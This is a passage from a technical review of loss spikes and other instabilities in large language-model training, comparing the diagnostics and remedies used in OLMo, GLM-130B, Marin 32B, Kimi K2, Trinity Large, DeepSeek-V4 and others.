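Ai2's *OLMo 2 32B* (2025) describes the largest run that used the OLMo 2 recipe. It reports problems with slow machines, checkpoint uploads and a software update after which the z-loss followed a slightly different trend. It doesn't mention loss spikes or divergence, which suggests that training was stable, though a published spike count would be stronger evidence.

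*Train Once, Answer All* (2025) describes an outside group's retraining of AI2's 1B model. The gradient norm stayed stable throughout, and neither it nor the loss had significant spikes. A 1B model is an easy case, since AI2's earlier experiments had found more spikes in larger models. The loss curve followed a very similar pattern to that of AI2's original 1B run. The gradient norms of the two runs had the same magnitude but matched less closely, so the details of a gradient-norm curve are harder to reproduce than those of a loss curve, even in a healthy run.

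The spikes returned in the next generation of models. According to *Olmo 3* (2025), these models largely follow the modelling and training of OLMo 2. The report plots the gradient norm smoothed over 20 steps, which hides short spikes. If the norm is normally 0.2 and jumps to 4 for one step, a 20-step average peaks at only 0.39.

In *Olmo Hybrid*, Merrill, Li and colleagues (2026) computed a more sensitive spike score, using the same limits as OLMo-core's stability monitor (six standard deviations and 128 values). The score was high and grew throughout training for Olmo 3 7B, but was lower and stayed flat for their hybrid model, which replaces three quarters of the attention layers with recurrent ones. They call this preliminary evidence that the hybrid design may be more stable. Their caution is justified because the two runs also had different learning rate schedules and data mixes.

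Olmo 3 7B nevertheless completed training on 5.9 trillion tokens and became a competitive model. A growing number of gradient-norm spikes had alarmed the team during the OLMo-0424 run, but the same pattern did no obvious harm in this one. Either the other fixes made the spikes less dangerous, or the run ended before they became dangerous.

There may be a more direct reason. *Cracks in the Foundation* (2026) mentions that all recent Olmo models use an optimizer that automatically skips any step with an abnormally high gradient norm. The program calculates the norm before it changes the weights, so it can discard an update based on a single reading. The norm gives almost no advance warning, but this method doesn't need any, and a false alarm wastes only one batch of data.

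The rule triggers very rarely, at least in that study's own runs, which were much shorter than Olmo 3's at 140 billion tokens each. It slightly affects controlled comparisons, because models that skip different steps no longer learn from exactly the same data.

### GLM-130B and the embedding layer

Researchers at Tsinghua University and the company Zhipu AI had traced spikes to the embeddings two years earlier. They trained GLM-130B in fp16 on 768 GPUs between May 6 and July 3, 2022, after more than 30 failed trials at that scale. *GLM-130B* (Zeng, Liu and colleagues, 2022) reports that they chose a normalisation method called DeepNorm because it kept the gradient norm small, without spikes early in training.

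Spikes still occurred and tended to become more frequent as training went on. Some recovered by themselves. Others began with a sudden jump in the gradient norm and ended in a loss spike or NaN. The team found that a collapse usually came a few steps after the jump, which is consistent with the ten-step window in *K2-Horizon*.

At the full batch size of 4,224 sequences, GLM-130B needed about 46,000 steps to train on 400 billion tokens. Each step took nearly two minutes on average, including interruptions. Three steps' warning would therefore have been about five minutes, enough for an automatic alarm but not for a person who checks the curves every hour.

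Norms for individual layers showed where the jumps came from. Early in training, the embedding layer's gradient norm was often orders of magnitude larger than that of any other layer, and it fluctuated wildly. A layer like this dominates the total. Suppose that the embedding layer has a norm of 100 and each of the model's 70 other layers a norm of 1. The total is

√(100² + 70 · 1²) ≈ 100.3

If the gradients of all 70 other layers tripled, the total gradient norm would rise only to about 103. An operator who plotted only the total norm would be tracking the embeddings without knowing it, and would miss almost any change in the rest of the network.

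The team couldn't freeze the embeddings, as researchers had done with the first layer of some vision models, because a language model has to learn them. Instead it shrank their gradient. For an embedding x, the program uses

α · x + (1 − α) · detach(x)

where "detach" tells the program to treat that copy as a constant when it calculates gradients. The two parts add up to x, so the predictions don't change, but the gradient shrinks to α times its former size. With α = 0.1, most of the spikes disappeared, at almost no cost in speed. The team preferred this to BLOOM's embedding norm, which lowers benchmark scores, and to bf16, which needed about 15% more memory in its tests.

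It is not obvious why shrinking the embedding gradient helps, since Adam cancels any constant factor in a layer's gradient. One possible reason is that GLM-130B clipped the total gradient norm at 1.0. If the embeddings have a gradient norm of 5 and all the other layers together have 0.2, clipping cuts every gradient to a fifth, which leaves the other layers with 0.04. If the embedding norm is first shrunk to 0.5, the total is about 0.54, so nothing is clipped. The shrinking may therefore have protected the rest of the network from jumps in the embedding gradient. Smaller gradients are also less likely to overflow in fp16.

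The final run still diverged three times late in training, and each time the team stabilised it by shrinking the embedding gradient further. This could have worked partly by temporarily slowing the embedding updates, because Adam's average of squared gradients takes several dozen steps to adjust to a smaller gradient. Such a slowdown can get a run past an unstable period without removing the cause. In tests on models with 350 million and 1.7 billion weights, *Spike No More* found that shrinking the embedding gradient did not completely prevent loss spikes.

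## Optimizer updates and the loss spikes of Marin 32B

Adam's slow response to smaller gradients may have helped GLM-130B get through its late divergences. When gradients suddenly grow, the same slowness makes updates too large, and an oversized update can damage a model before the loss looks unusual. The Marin 32B team monitored update size, tried to limit it, and published the results.

### How an update can jump

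Adam's running average of squared gradients, v, moves only a fraction 1 − β₂ of the way towards the latest squared gradient at each step. After a sudden jump in gradient size, Adam therefore still divides by something close to the old size.

Suppose a weight's gradient has been 0.001 for a long time and jumps to 0.01. Ignoring momentum (the averaging of the gradient itself), the first step after the jump with β₂ = 0.999 is

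0.01 / √(0.999 · 0.001² + 0.001 · 0.01²) ≈ 9.5

times the normal size. With β₂ = 0.95 it is

0.01 / √(0.95 · 0.001² + 0.05 · 0.01²) ≈ 4.1

times the normal size. However large the jump, this factor can't exceed 1/√(1 − β₂), which is about 32 for 0.999 and 4.5 for 0.95.

Momentum reduces the effect, because with β₁ = 0.9 only a tenth of a new gradient enters the average immediately. If the gradient stays at 0.01, the step grows to about 5.2 times its normal size after 17 steps with β₂ = 0.999, but never exceeds 1.1 times its normal size with β₂ = 0.95. A lower β₂ therefore protects well against a lasting jump in the gradient, though it makes v a noisier estimate.

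Updates can also grow without any lag. In healthy training, much of each gradient is sampling noise that changes sign from step to step, and momentum averages most of it away. A weight whose gradients were pure noise would have a typical step of about 0.23 times the learning rate. If its gradients then began to have the same sign from step to step, the step would grow to the full learning rate, more than four times as large, even though the gradients were no bigger.

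This helps explain how the update norm, the length of the total change to the weights, can rise before the gradient norm does. A layer with tiny gradients adds little to the gradient norm. But Adam rescales each weight's gradient, so the same layer contributes to the update norm roughly in proportion to its number of weights. A sudden change in that layer can therefore produce a large update while the total gradient norm still looks normal.

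### What earlier studies found

Wortsman, Dettmers and colleagues (2023), in *Stable and low-precision training for large-scale vision-language models*, measured the lag in CLIP models, which learn to match images with captions. For each layer they computed

RMS = √(mean of g²/v)

where g is the current gradient. The value is about 1 when v is up to date and much larger when v lags behind a jump. Of 30 loss spikes, 28 came one to eight steps after a spike in this ratio. By chance, only about 1% would have.

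That is a strong association, but it doesn't show how often a warning was followed by a loss spike. Only the ratio in the patch embedding, the layer that turns pieces of an image into vectors, predicted loss spikes. Spikes became more common with larger models, larger batches and higher learning rates. Lowering β₂ removed them, but lowering it too far slowed learning.

Wortsman and colleagues recommended dividing a layer's learning rate by this ratio whenever the ratio exceeds 1. On their largest model, this method and gradient clipping both removed the instability, but their method gave better accuracy. In one example, the loss spike also came with gradients so large that the fp16 loss scale dropped many times. Oversized updates could therefore have caused some of the loss-scale collapses that Meta saw in OPT-175B, though nobody has shown this.

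A team at Meta that included Susan Zhang, one of OPT-175B's developers, proposed a different mechanism in the same month. Molybog, Albert and colleagues (2023), in *A Theory on Adam Instability in Large-Scale Machine Learning*, studied models with 7, 30, 65 and 546 billion weights, all trained with β₂ = 0.95. The two smaller models had no explosive spikes, the 65B had moderate ones and the 546B had many. Most of those in the 546B run passed within about a dozen steps. The theory explains a spike as follows:

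1. An early layer learns its task well, and its gradients fall far below ε, the constant of 10⁻⁸ in Adam's denominator. Its updates shrink almost to zero.
2. Because the layer's weights hardly move and the batches are very large, it receives nearly the same gradient at every step.
3. The other layers keep changing, until some batch requires a change in the early layer and produces a gradient above ε.
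4. Most weights in that layer then move by close to the full learning rate at once, in a direction that does little to lower the loss. The next gradient is larger still, which sets off a chain reaction.
5. The gradients soon begin to vary widely from step to step. They stop agreeing, and the loss usually comes back down.

With ε = 10⁻⁸, a weight with a steady gradient of 10⁻⁹ moves by 10⁻⁹/(10⁻⁹ + 10⁻⁸), or 9%, of the learning rate. With a steady gradient of 10⁻⁷, it moves by 91%. The step can therefore grow tenfold without any lag in v.

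Around two spikes in the 546B run, the gradient norms of the early layers rose one step before the loss did, and four layers had norms well below ε beforehand. The theory also explains why skipping a batch can prevent a spike even if the same batch is harmless later, since the batch does damage only while the layer is in this vulnerable state. But Molybog and colleagues blamed Adam largely because all the large unstable runs had used it, and they acknowledged that they needed to compare it with another optimizer. They also couldn't explain why the loss sometimes fails to return to its old level, the question Marin's team later faced.

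A newer theory explains loss spikes without relying on unusual data or tiny gradients. *Adaptive Preconditioners Trigger Loss Spikes in Adam* (Bai, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) starts with a simple loss, ½θ², for a single weight θ. Plain gradient descent converges on this loss at any learning rate below 2, but Adam spiked even at rates far below that.

The reason is that Adam's effective learning rate is α/√v, and it rises as the gradients shrink. On a curve with curvature λ, steps begin to overshoot by more and more once

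α/√v > (2/λ) · (1 + β₁)/(1 − β₁)

With λ = 1 and β₁ = 0.9, the limit is 38, and the loss spiked at about that value whatever the learning rate. At first v keeps falling while the new gradients grow, because it still consists mostly of older, larger squared gradients. Bai and colleagues found that lowering β₂ reduces spikes, as Wortsman and colleagues had, and report that the mechanism also operates in transformers. If so, successful training can itself make updates unstable, and searching the data for a bad batch may find only what triggered the spike.

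### Seventy thousand steps of tolerated spikes

Marin 32B began in 2025 as a Llama-style model without QK-norm. It had 64 layers and the same dimensions as OLMo 2 32B. Marin used AdamW with a peak learning rate of 7 × 10⁻⁴. For most of the run, batches held 33.6 million tokens, roughly three to eight times as many as those of Marin's 8B model. The 32B model spiked much more than the 8B, which is unsurprising because Wortsman and colleagues had found more spikes with larger models and larger batches.

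The operators tolerated the spikes for about 70,000 steps, or 2.3 trillion tokens, because the loss recovered quickly each time. Marin's June 2025 report also cites the 32B model's large lead over the project's other models at the same amount of compute. That lead was a weak reason to expect stability, because the data and batch size were different, as the report acknowledges, and because a model can learn quickly until it fails.

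The Marin team added instruments and found that spikes in the update norm always came before spikes in the gradient norm, and that large gradient norms typically came before spikes in the loss. The June report compares this order to the finding of Wortsman and colleagues.

Neither of Marin's accounts gives the number of steps between these signals or the number of update spikes that no loss spike followed. The order makes sense, though, because the damage from an oversized update can't appear in the loss or gradient until the next step. This makes the update norm more useful than the gradient norm for an automatic filter, which can reduce or discard a bad update before applying it.

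### Three limits that did not end the spikes

The team first tried tighter gradient clipping, lowering the limit from 1.0 to 0.2 at about step 56,400. The new limit was roughly the normal gradient norm in this run, so even a very unusual batch could no longer contribute a larger gradient than an ordinary one, but the spikes continued.

Clipping the total gradient norm does little about a jump in a single layer. Suppose the total norm is 0.2 and one layer's norm jumps from 0.01 to 0.1. The total rises only to about 0.22, so clipping it back to 0.2 scales every gradient down by about a tenth. The layer's gradient is still about nine times its normal size when it reaches Adam.

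At step 72,233, the Marin team began to clip the optimizer updates themselves. The filter tracked the average and standard deviation of the last 128 update norms, and shrank any update whose norm was more than two standard deviations above the average. According to Marin's retrospective, this didn't prevent spikes but may have made them less severe. The Google Open Source Blog's account of the same run says "Nothing helped" about all the attempted fixes.

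Update clipping has the same weakness if the norm covers the whole model, as it apparently did here. If one of 64 equal layers took steps five times their normal length, the total update norm would rise by only about 17%. Even if clipping brought the total back to normal, that layer would still move 4.3 times as far as usual. Wortsman and colleagues' remedy works on each layer separately, and they had found the warning in only one layer. *In-Depth Configuration*, the documentation for Marin's training library, Levanter, lists a version of their method as an option that is off by default. Marin's table of settings doesn't include it, so the run probably didn't test the remedy that had inspired the team.

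The third limit, suggested by Luca Soldaini, one of OLMo 2's developers, skipped suspicious steps. AI2's rule, in OLMo-core's *Source code for olmo_core.optim.skip_step_optimizer*, skips an update if the loss or gradient norm is more than six standard deviations above its recent average. Marin used two standard deviations, which is low enough that even a healthy run would skip many harmless steps. Skipped steps appear in Marin's published curves as updates of zero, which a reader could mistake for a fault.

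It's unclear which signal Marin's filter tested. According to the retrospective, it was the update norm, but Levanter's documentation describes a test of the loss and gradient norm, like the one in AI2's filter. If the documentation describes the code that ran, the filter could not stop an oversized update that came with a normal gradient norm. It would react to the damage at the next step, which could partly explain why skipping failed.

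### The spike that did not settle back

Near step 80,000 came the small spike that left the loss slightly higher than before. Skipping the step where the trouble began did not solve the problem, and further spikes followed. The team then tried three larger changes, each starting from the weights at step 80,000:

| Change | Attention | Optimizer | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rebuilt optimizer state | Unchanged | AdamW with a reconstructed state | Stable gradients for a few thousand steps, then spikes |
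| Muon | Unchanged | Muon, learning rate 2 × 10⁻³ | Spikes slightly later, then a rising loss |
| QK-norm | QK-norm added | AdamW with its old state, learning rate warmed up again | No more spikes |

The team's first attempt, which it called "necromancy", reconstructed the optimizer's state and included a history of earlier updates so that update clipping would have valid averages from the start. The exact length of the stable period is uncertain because the figures in the retrospective's summary are inconsistent. It lists about 2,000 steps and 20 billion tokens for the failed restarts, but 2,000 steps at this batch size would be 67 billion tokens.

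Muon is an optimizer that evens out each weight matrix's update across directions. The loss at first looked better with Muon than with AdamW, but the team attributes this to a warm-up still under way for the parameters that Adam still handled. After the spikes returned, the team let the run continue for a while, and the loss began to climb. The team had not tuned Muon for this model, so the failure shows little about Muon in general.

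Adding QK-norm, which normalises the queries and keys, changed what the attention layers compute, so the loss jumped at first. The embeddings and feed-forward layers kept what they had learned, and the loss soon recovered.

The loss recovered after 6.5 billion tokens according to the June report, and after about 10 billion according to the retrospective. These figures correspond to about 190 and 300 steps, both well within the 1,000-step warm-up of the learning rate. A low learning rate temporarily reduces the loss, and the June report attributes a dip below the old loss curve to the warm-up, after which the loss settled at a slightly better level. The shorter recovery time may mark when the loss first reached the old curve, and the longer one when it settled. Either way, the recovery took a tiny fraction of the 6.4 trillion tokens that Marin's model card lists for the finished model.

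The spikes did not return in the 80,000 steps before the final training phase. In its retrospective, the team regrets not testing QK-norm earlier and says it lost time and compute to the delay. It discarded little compute, though, because the final model kept the weights from all 80,000 spiky steps. Waiting carried a greater risk, because the operators could not have known whether the model would still be recoverable.

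### How well the evidence points to attention

Marin's team concluded that the instability came from the attention layers rather than the optimizer's state. There is good evidence against the optimizer's state as the cause. At β₂ = 0.95, Levanter's default, Adam's average of squared gradients covers only about 20 steps. The run with the rebuilt state became unstable again after a few thousand steps, when almost nothing of the original averages could have remained. The restart with QK-norm kept the old state and didn't spike.

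Muon's failure to stop the spikes also suggests that a lagging v was not the whole cause. Muon keeps no running average of squared gradients for the weight matrices it handles, so a lagging average can't make their updates jump. However, the untuned learning rate could have caused the spikes under Muon. Molybog and colleagues' theory is hard to test here without gradient norms for each layer. With a total gradient norm of 0.2, the typical gradient of one weight is about 10⁻⁶, a hundred times Levanter's default ε, but gradients in some early layers could have been far smaller.

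The hardware, data mixture and batch size are unlikely to have caused the spikes, because none of them changed when the team added QK-norm and the spikes stopped. The run had been on the same group of Google TPU chips since step 21,010. OLMo 2 32B, which had the same dimensions and used QK-norm, has no reported loss spikes, but it differed from Marin 32B in other ways, including where it placed its normalisation layers.

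Nobody tested the learning-rate warm-up for AdamW without QK-norm, so the warm-up's separate effect is unknown. It is still an unlikely explanation, because Levanter's re-warm-up ends at the peak learning rate. Unless the team also lowered that peak, the optimizer was soon taking full-sized steps again.

The accident with update clipping is harder to dismiss. The team unintentionally left clipping off from about step 74,000 to step 80,000, or about 200 billion tokens. According to the Google Open Source Blog, one researcher kept the run going on most days, which may be why nobody noticed sooner. Clipping had been on for fewer than 1,800 steps before that, so the original run hardly tested it. The bad spike came at the end of the period without clipping, and the team acknowledges in its retrospective that the lack of clipping may have contributed.

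The restart with the rebuilt state partly answers this objection, because it had the update history that clipping needs and the spikes still returned. So clipping probably couldn't repair the weights from step 80,000, but it might have prevented the problem from developing. The team could have tested this by restarting from a checkpoint before step 74,000 and keeping clipping on. Levanter keeps a permanent checkpoint every 10,000 steps by default, so one from step 70,000 probably existed. Replaying the next 10,000 steps would have used about 336 billion tokens, or 5% of the whole run, and the team had another fix to try that needed much less compute.

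Marin's 22B and 70B trial runs also lacked QK-norm but had smooth loss curves, even though the 70B model was more than twice the size of the 32B. This is the best evidence that attention without QK-norm was not enough to cause the spikes. Marin's accounts don't give the length of these trials, which may have been too short to show the problem. AI2's flawed initialisation caused visible trouble in a 7B model only after about 2 trillion tokens. But the 32B model was already spiking well before its bad spike, so if the trials covered a comparable stretch of training, something else about the 32B run must have contributed.

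The learning rate is an obvious possible cause of the spikes. Lowering it was Meta's main remedy for OPT-175B, but neither of Marin's accounts lists it among the attempted fixes. Molybog and colleagues' 30B model had no explosive spikes at a learning rate of about 10⁻⁴, a seventh of Marin's peak. The two models differed in too many other ways for this comparison to show whether the learning rate was responsible, but restarting Marin at a lower rate without QK-norm would have been a useful test and taken little compute.

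The team also reached its conclusion about attention by elimination, and neither account of the 32B run reports how large the attention scores were before the change. When its 8B model had trouble, by contrast, the team measured the growing weights of the output layer before choosing a fix.

Attention and Adam's lag may both have contributed to the spikes. When attention scores become very large, a layer puts nearly all its attention on one token, and the gradients of the weights that produce the scores shrink towards zero. Adam's v shrinks with them, so the next large gradient can cause an oversized update. This would explain why the update norm moved first and why QK-norm ended the spikes, but it remains a guess without the attention scores from the weeks before step 80,000.

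## Attention logits and expert load in later runs

Several later teams tracked attention scores, which a training program already calculates at every step. Each score belongs to one part of one layer, so a bad value can show where the trouble is, unlike the loss or the total gradient norm. Those teams whose models contain many separate experts also tracked how evenly the work was spread among the experts.

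### How attention collapses onto one token

An attention layer lets each token draw on information from other tokens. It has many heads that work in parallel. For each token, a head computes a query vector q and a key vector k, and the attention logit between tokens i and j is

zᵢⱼ = (qᵢ · kⱼ)/√d

where d is the number of entries in each vector, often 128. The softmax function turns these logits into weights that add up to 1:

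aᵢⱼ = exp(zᵢⱼ) / Σₘ exp(zᵢₘ)

Suppose a head looks at 1,000 tokens, and one of them has a higher logit than the other 999, which are all equal:

| Lead of the top logit | Weight a on that token | a · (1 − a) |
|---|---|---|
| 3.5 | 3.2% | 0.03 |
| 7 | 52% | 0.25 |
| 14 | 99.9% | 0.0008 |
| 28 | almost exactly 100% | 0.0000000007 |

The last column is the rate at which the weight responds to a small change in its logit. As this rate approaches zero, so does the gradient that could correct the head. The collapse can happen quickly because each logit is a product of a query and a key. If the queries and keys both double in length, every logit quadruples, and a lead of 3.5 becomes 14.

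Only the differences between logits matter, so a huge maximum doesn't prove that a head has collapsed. *MUON-RT Reusing the Teacher's Trajectory for Momentum-Free Muon for LLM Self-Distillation* (2026) reports a maximum of about 4,800 in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a finished model that works well. In that model, 26 to 28 heads exceed 100 because the model adds constant terms to its queries and keys.

### QK-norm and the experiments on small models

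QK-norm rescales the queries and keys before the head multiplies them:

q̂ = γ · q/RMS(q)  and  k̂ = γ′ · k/RMS(k)

RMS is the root mean square of a vector's entries, and γ and γ′ are learned multipliers. With both multipliers at 1, each query and key vector has length √d, so no logit can exceed √d, or 11.3 for d = 128. A head can still concentrate on one token, since that token's logit can exceed the others by up to 22.6. Only the multipliers can raise the limit, so the weights that produce the queries and keys can now grow without making the logits grow.

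*YuLan-Mini* (2024) reports that the extra calculation in one version of QK-norm lengthened training by 34% with otherwise identical software settings. Later teams have reduced this slowdown by merging the normalisation with neighbouring operations.

In *Small-scale proxies for large-scale Transformer training instabilities*, Wortsman, Liu and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2023) reproduced the logit growth that other researchers had seen in an image model with 22 billion weights. They did so in much smaller language models by raising the learning rate. Without QK-norm, the highest learning rate at which a model could train fell as models got bigger. With QK-norm, a 1.2B model trained successfully at a learning rate of 0.3, more than 400 times the peak rate of Marin 32B.

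The team then tried to predict a failure. It recorded the largest logit in the first layer at step 2,000 for several model sizes and learning rates. Every run with a value above 10,000 diverged. The team used a curve fitted to the smaller models to predict that a 4.8B model would cross that level at a learning rate of 0.01. It trained the model, which diverged with a maximum logit close to the predicted one. A forecast from small runs is more useful than a warning a few steps ahead because a team can change the design before it pays for the large run.

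The team also imposed large logits artificially and found that they did harm, a kind of evidence that live runs rarely provide. In a model with 10 million weights, the loss got worse once the logits reached about 1,000. At 10,000, it was worse than that of a model with no attention or feed-forward layers.

Two things limit how far this applies to runs like Marin 32B, whose spikes ended when the team added QK-norm. Wortsman and colleagues studied slow divergence, not sudden spikes. They also found the same instability with attention that doesn't use softmax, so collapse onto one token can't be the whole explanation. The growth of the queries and keys themselves seems to be part of the problem.

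### Output logits and Marin 8B's slow rise

A language model also produces logits at its output, one for each token y in the vocabulary. The probability of token i is

pᵢ = exp(yᵢ)/Z,  where Z = Σⱼ exp(yⱼ)

Adding the same number to every output logit changes Z but leaves the probabilities as they were. The ordinary loss therefore doesn't stop the logits from drifting up or down together. Large values cause rounding errors, especially in bf16. z-loss adds a penalty to the loss:

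10⁻⁴ · (ln Z)²

The penalty is 0.01 when ln Z is 10 and 1.0 when it is 100, so it is negligible in a healthy model and strong in one whose ln Z has drifted far from zero. In the small-model experiments, output logits diverged towards the end of training in models without weight decay, and z-loss prevented this at every size.

Marin's 8B model also had a slow rise in loss late in training, which a z-loss of the same strength stopped. The team had found that the model responded poorly to fine-tuning and suspected that its learning rate was still too high. In a side experiment, the team lowered the rate from 1.7 × 10⁻⁴ to 1.7 × 10⁻⁵ over about 100 billion tokens. The loss was still falling when the rate passed 3 × 10⁻⁵, but it later began to rise. The team tried again with slightly different data and stopped lowering the rate at 3 × 10⁻⁵, but the loss still crept up.

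Logged norms had shown that the rise came from the output layer's growing weights. Removing weight decay, one of the failed remedies, may have sped up this growth, judging by the small-model results. According to Marin's retrospective, the team left z-loss out of the original run because training was stable and they wanted a simple setup. The team later made z-loss the default.

The norm of the output layer is not a reliable warning sign by itself. In later Marin experiments that used z-loss from the start, this norm was higher than without z-loss, but the multipliers of the normalisation just before the output layer were lower. The logits depend on both, so a larger output layer can be harmless. Logging ln Z or the largest output logit is a more direct way to measure logit drift.

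### Kimi K2's limit on attention logits

The Chinese company Moonshot AI changed its training plan before a full run began because of high attention logits in a smaller trial. Its report, *Kimi K2* (2025), describes a model with 1.04 trillion weights, about 32 billion of which are active for each token. The team wanted to train it with Muon, which had given better results per token than AdamW in its earlier experiments. But when the team tried Muon on a model with 53 billion weights, the maximum attention logit quickly passed 1,000. The team associates values this large with loss spikes and occasional divergence, but doesn't report whether the loss spiked in this trial.

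QK-norm was not an option, because K2 uses a compressed form of attention that never fully reconstructs the keys when the finished model is in use. The team instead wrote a rule called QK-Clip. After each optimizer step, the program looks at S, the largest logit each head produced on that batch. If S is above a threshold τ, it computes

γ = τ/S

and multiplies the head's query weights and key weights by √γ each. (The parts that encode position need slightly different treatment because all heads share one set of position keys.) With τ = 100 and a maximum of 400, γ is 0.25, so the program halves both sets of weights, and the same text would now give a maximum of 100. The correction comes after the step, so it doesn't alter the predictions or gradients that produced the reading.

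In the full run, the maximum logit rose rapidly to 100 and stayed there for about the first 30% of steps, then fell by itself to a lower, stable range. An appendix to *Kimi K2* reports that 12.7% of heads (about 500 of the 3,904 across 61 layers) triggered the rule at least once in the first 70,000 steps, and none did afterwards. The two accounts agree, since 70,000 steps is 30% of a run of about 233,000, and the plotted curve extends past 200,000.

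The K2 team clearly acted on the signal. The evidence that the rule prevented spikes is weaker, because nobody trained K2 without it. The team compared two 3B models, one of them with a strict threshold of 30, and found almost no difference in loss. This suggests the rule is harmless, but it doesn't show that the rule is effective, because neither model was reported to be unstable.

The team also hypothesizes that Muon makes logits grow because its updates are more even than Adam's, which are strong in a few directions of a weight matrix and weak in the rest. Muon's updates may therefore line up more often with directions that are already strong in the weights and strengthen them further. Growth in the query weights and growth in the key weights then multiply in the logits. If this is right, Marin's attempt to rescue its 32B model with Muon, without changing attention, was a poor test of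 whether AdamW had caused the spikes.

The accounts differ greatly on how large attention logits can safely get. Small models diverged when theirs exceeded 10,000, Moonshot worried at 1,000 and set its limit at 100, and the Qwen model works at 4,800. A steep rise within one run is probably more informative than any particular value.

### Why teams monitor the load on experts

K2 is a mixture-of-experts (MoE) model. In most of its layers, many smaller feed-forward networks, called experts, replace the usual single one. A router scores every expert for each token, sends the token to the few with the highest scores, and adds up their outputs, weighted by score. K2 uses 8 of 384 experts per token. This limits the computation per token in a very large model, but it creates a feedback loop, which *Motif 3* (2026) calls a central challenge of training such models. An expert that receives few tokens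 learns little, so the router becomes less likely to choose it, and it receives even fewer. An overloaded expert also delays the GPUs that hold the other experts.

A common measure of imbalance is

MaxVio = (largest load − average load)/average load

where an expert's load is the number of tokens it receives. A value of 0 means perfect balance, and 1 means that the busiest expert has twice the average load. If each token goes to 4 of 256 experts, the worst possible value is 63, when every token goes to the same expert.

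A high load on one expert doesn't always mean that the router has learned something bad. According to *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026), about 5% of the tokens in one run were padding, filler that makes sequences equal in length. The padding tokens in a batch all went to the same expert. In a model with 4 of 256 experts active for each token, an average expert receives 1.6% of the tokens, so padding alone could give one expert about three times the average load.

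### The discarded runs behind Trinity Large

Arcee AI trained three MoE models with 6, 26 and 400 billion weights. *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (Sirovatka, Jaghouar and colleagues, 2026) states in its abstract that all three "completed training with zero loss spikes". Its discussion section describes what happened before the successful run of the largest model, Trinity Large.

In the first few runs, the loss fell as expected and the experts had roughly equal loads. Then the routing drifted, and MaxVio, which had been stable, climbed suddenly as some experts collapsed. The loss and benchmark scores stopped improving. The team lowered the learning rate, removed weight decay from the normalisation layers, and changed a small constant in those layers. Each change helped for a while before the same failure returned. By the tests used here, this was a structural anomaly. It involved no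 loss spike, so a count of loss spikes might have been zero even if it had included the failed runs.

Short of time, the team made six changes at once:

- a new rule for balancing the load;
- bf16 in place of an 8-bit number format for much of the arithmetic;
- z-loss;
- an additional penalty on uneven load within each sequence;
- six ordinary layers before the first MoE layer, up from three;
- a mask that stops tokens from attending to other documents in the same sequence.

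The collapse did not return, but without separate tests nobody knows which changes were necessary.

The reasoning behind the balancing rule is plausible. The usual method adds a bias to each expert's score when the router makes its choice. After each step, the program raises the bias by a fixed amount if the expert's load was below average and lowers it by the same amount if it was above. Because the amount is fixed, the bias keeps jumping back and forth around its ideal value. Arcee's rule scales the change by

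tanh(2 · (average load − load)/average load)

and smooths it over time. An expert whose load is 1% below average now gets about 2% of the full adjustment. But the two smaller Trinity models, with 128 experts per layer, used almost the old rule and finished without trouble. The old rule was therefore not enough to cause a collapse by itself.

One of the six changes, z-loss, cannot explain the initial recovery, because a bug had set its weight to zero. The largest output logit kept growing, which worried the team enough to introduce z-loss in the middle of the run. By then the planned weight of 10⁻⁴ destabilised the network, so the team settled on 10⁻⁶, which stopped the growth. The planned weight was probably too strong because the logits had already drifted a long way, so the penalty pushed hard in the same direction on every token. Trinity Large's loss curve has no spike, even though the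 model trained for some time without this important safeguard.

### Trouble inside the experts

Expert load doesn't reveal every collapse. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) describes experts that died while the router still sent them a normal number of tokens. Their outputs shrank towards zero, and their weights stopped growing or decayed. One reason was a poor balance between these experts and another expert in the same layer that processes every token. The team concluded that load is a poor alarm for this failure and recommended logging the size of each expert's outputs and weights. The warning sign is a fall in the ratio of the smallest value to the median across experts.

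The opposite problem also occurred. In the deepest layers, the outputs of one or two experts grew explosively while the median expert stayed normal. The team compared three versions of the run:

| Version | Expert outputs in the last layers | Training loss |
|---|---|---|
| No limit | Exploded | Normal |
| Limit on the experts' weights | Exploded later | Normal |
| Limit on values inside the experts | Stayed bounded | Normal |

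The loss stayed normal in every version, so an operator who watched only the loss could not have told them apart. For the same reason, the comparison doesn't prove that the explosion would have ruined the model. The team was concerned about numerical overflow later on.

In other models, similar growth did coincide with loss spikes. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) describes a preliminary run in which the loss spiked sharply as the outputs of the MoE layers grew rapidly, which had not happened in smaller models. Two changes to the routing did not stop it, but a version of z-loss applied to the MoE outputs did. This suggests that in this case the size of the outputs mattered more than the choice of experts.

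*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports the same association in a much larger model, with 1.6 trillion weights, and a smaller one with 284 billion. Rollbacks helped only temporarily, because the spikes came back. The team found that they were consistently tied to extreme values in the MoE layers and that routing seemed to make these worse. It used two remedies:

1. **Older weights for routing.** The program chooses experts with a slightly outdated copy of the weights, so that the router and the rest of the network no longer change in lockstep. This makes steps about 20% slower, so the program does it only after a spike. It rolls back a short distance, trains in this mode for a while, and then returns to normal.
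2. **Clamping.** Inside each expert, the program multiplies two sets of values. It keeps one set between −10 and 10 and caps the other at 10, which removes the extreme products.

DeepSeek's team says that both remedies worked but that it doesn't fully understand why. The report gives no spike counts with and without each remedy, so it doesn't prove what caused the spikes. Routing and extreme values could well reinforce each other. An expert with very large outputs changes the next router's input, which can cause the router to send that expert even more similar tokens.

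Different problems seem to start in different layers. In *Motif 3*, the earliest MoE layers were the most prone to uneven load. In preliminary experiments for Laguna M.1, experts began to collapse after about 450 billion tokens, and the collapse spread through the first three MoE layers until training diverged. In Step 3.5 Flash, outputs exploded in the last layers. An average over all layers could hide both kinds of problem. Several teams now treat the early layers differently. Trinity Large has no experts in its first six, and DeepSeek-V4 uses a fixed rule instead of a learned router in its first three.

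Loss spikes in early experiments for Step 3.5 Flash could also be mistaken for noise. The loss sometimes jumped and didn't recover, but restarting from a nearby checkpoint often avoided the jump. Simulations suggested that the cause was one part of the Muon calculation, where rounding errors in bf16 could very occasionally build up to extreme values. The team switched only that part to fp16, which rounds more finely, and the spikes did not recur. If a fault occurs at random, then, a successful restart is weak evidence that nothing was wrong.

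### What a run without loss spikes proves

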